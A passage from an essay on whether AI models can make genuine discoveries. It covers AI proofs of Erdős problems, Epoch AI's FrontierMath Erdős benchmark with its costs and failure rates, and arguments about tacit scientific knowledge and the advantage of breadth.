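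In the same discussion, one commenter thought the model had been lucky to find a random process that gave the required probabilities directly, since closely related processes seemed not to. Another answered that this process works for a good reason, but still suspected some luck, because AI systems did not do well enough on similar problems to find such things every time. Somebody then asked the model to reconstruct how it had reached its solution. A commenter found the reply somewhat helpful but inconclusive on the most important steps. We therefore can't tell from the proof whether the model saw the connection directly or tried many possibilities until one worked.

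The link was also useful well beyond problem 1196. According to Alexeev and colleagues, a similar autonomous run proved another conjecture from 1966. For a new proof of a theorem that Lichtman had already proved, people contributed the random process and suggested two of the lemmas (intermediate results), and GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the rest. The human authors wrote and reviewed the final versions of all the proofs. Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means working out how it relates to earlier work and what else it could lead to. AI tools made generation and verification very fast here, but digestion remained slow and needed experts. This suggests that recognising the importance of a connection still depended largely on people.

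### Many attempts and a few proofs

Other models could sometimes solve the same problems once somebody asked them to. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *First AI solution on FrontierMath* that Price and Kevin Barreto got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from a collection of unsolved problems. When Epoch then gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4, each solved it at least some of the time. This gives some support to the quip on Marginal Revolution that people just hadn't asked.

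In May 2026, while testing an unreleased model, OpenAI obtained a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results that a model called Astra had obtained on long-standing problems. Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof, completed before that announcement, that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

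Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues that often the only barrier is asking the right question. He notes that people got older models to prove one of the ten results after OpenAI announced it. But those people had a hint that OpenAI lacked, because they knew an AI system could solve the problem. Gick and Holyoak's students also did far better once they knew there was something to find.

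We also need to know how many problems the models failed to solve. OpenAI gave a cost of about $2,000, which Zvi reports as the total for all ten and Willison (2026) as the limit for each. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. He also mentions that Anthropic had recently spent $100,000 on a search for weaknesses in cryptography, and had prompted the model not to settle for easy findings. Swanson's list of successes also left out the number of failures.

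Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) does report failures as well as successes. Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered difficult and important. Epoch gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models could search an offline library of mathematics papers but not the internet. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

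Epoch then ran more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved three further problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. The successful ones account for at most about $5,400 of that, even taking the top of each one's cost range, so more than 97 per cent of the money went on attempts that failed. Bloom had already chosen the questions, and a system that also had to find its own would presumably waste more.

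Part of this cost comes from writing proofs in Lean rather than from the mathematics. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the computer-checkable version took 1.2 million lines. A model might therefore find a good argument, but the money could run out before it finished writing the argument in Lean.

Epoch's result soon looked dated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch links to both Lean proofs and papers from this release. A computer can check the reasoning in a Lean proof, but mathematicians have to check a paper themselves. Even with a Lean proof, as SiliconANGLE explained about OpenAI's ten results in August, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem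 and decide whether the result is important. None of the ten had been peer reviewed when OpenAI announced them.

So Patel's premise that models had not made a single discovery no longer holds, at least in mathematics. But the Erdős problems were already on a public list, so the models didn't have to work out which of the endless consequences of known mathematics would interest people. Lean also helps because it can score attempts automatically. If Kokotajlo is right that models learn what their training rewards, we would expect them to make progress in mathematics before medicine, since a developer can reward a correct proof without waiting for a clinical trial. The record fits that prediction, but it doesn't show how much such training contributed to any of these proofs.

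### Whether the intelligence is in the text

Some sceptics think that these systems owe their apparent progress to the people who write the text they learn from. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) discuss a simplified version of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but models were solving it about a year later. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to what people had since written about the puzzle, or to people's corrections to the models, rather than to better reasoning. When they invented a new version, a panel of models gave starkly different answers from a panel of people. Collins and Thorne expect models to catch up on that version too, once enough people have discussed it.

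They also argue that models miss much of what scientists know, because scientists often pass it on in conversation before anyone writes it down. Early builders of one type of laser, for example, could follow the circuit diagram and still build a laser that didn't work. The wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, so one group mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode instead of leaving it on the bench. People who had spent time with that group copied the arrangement, often without knowing why it helped. A model that had read only the diagram would have lacked this information, so its failure would not be a retrieval failure.

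Scientists also learn from conversation what to ignore. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that challenged the standard type of detector. They decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and recognised the style of a fringe paper. Gwern's critic would have to make similar judgements about thousands of candidate links. If it relied too much on what most texts support, it would also reject good new ideas, because nobody has written in support of them yet.

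This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to automate the whole process. The broader claim, that models improve because people write more, doesn't fit the proof of problem 1196. Mathematicians had not published that method, so the model could not have copied it, although it built on much that they had written. Epoch's test addresses the same objection by using problems nobody had solved when the models' training data ended. Collins and Thorne also tested models from about spring 2025, before any of these results.

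Their position is consistent with such successes. They accept that machines may contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example, but proving a theorem that somebody has already stated fits the description at least as well. On this reading, the 2026 record is little evidence of what machines can do in subjects where researchers still disagree about what counts as a good question.

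### The advantage of breadth

Patel's question about missing discoveries can also be a reason to expect many discoveries from future models. He told Alexander and Kokotajlo that if a person who had memorised as much as a model would make many discoveries, then a model that learned to connect what it knows should make them too, on a scale no person could match. Kokotajlo admitted that his scenario, which forecast extremely rapid AI progress by 2027, had not taken much account of this and might therefore be too cautious.

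The possible advantage is large because the number of pairs of fields grows faster than the number of fields. Out of a hundred fields, someone who has mastered three can look for connections between three pairs, while a model that has mastered all hundred can look between 4,950. People partly make up for this by working together, as in Dunbar's laboratory meetings, but the members of a group have to find out what the others know, and most specialists never meet.

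Patel gave some evidence that models already help people most with subjects they don't know well. A senior AI researcher had told him that models saved him four to eight hours a week on subjects he understood well, and about 24 hours a week on unfamiliar ones. This is one person's estimate from 2025. Kokotajlo suggested that the difference arises because someone new to a subject spends much of his time looking up things a model has already read. The model's breadth helps here, but by supplying known facts rather than connecting them.

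The proof of problem 1196 is not a clear example of superhuman breadth either. Many mathematicians know both Markov chains and the von Mangoldt function, and Tao and his colleagues extended the method within a few weeks of seeing it. The model may have had an advantage because it didn't share the specialists' habits, or simply because it could make a long attempt at low cost. The AI proof that Quanta describes is closer to what Patel had in mind, because it used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem.

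Outside mathematics, AI systems with broad knowledge will suggest connections much faster than anyone can test them. A model could search the medical literature for links like the one Swanson found between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, and it might find a thousand that are as plausible. Doctors would then have a thousand trials to run, and few researchers followed up even the Albany trial of fish oil.
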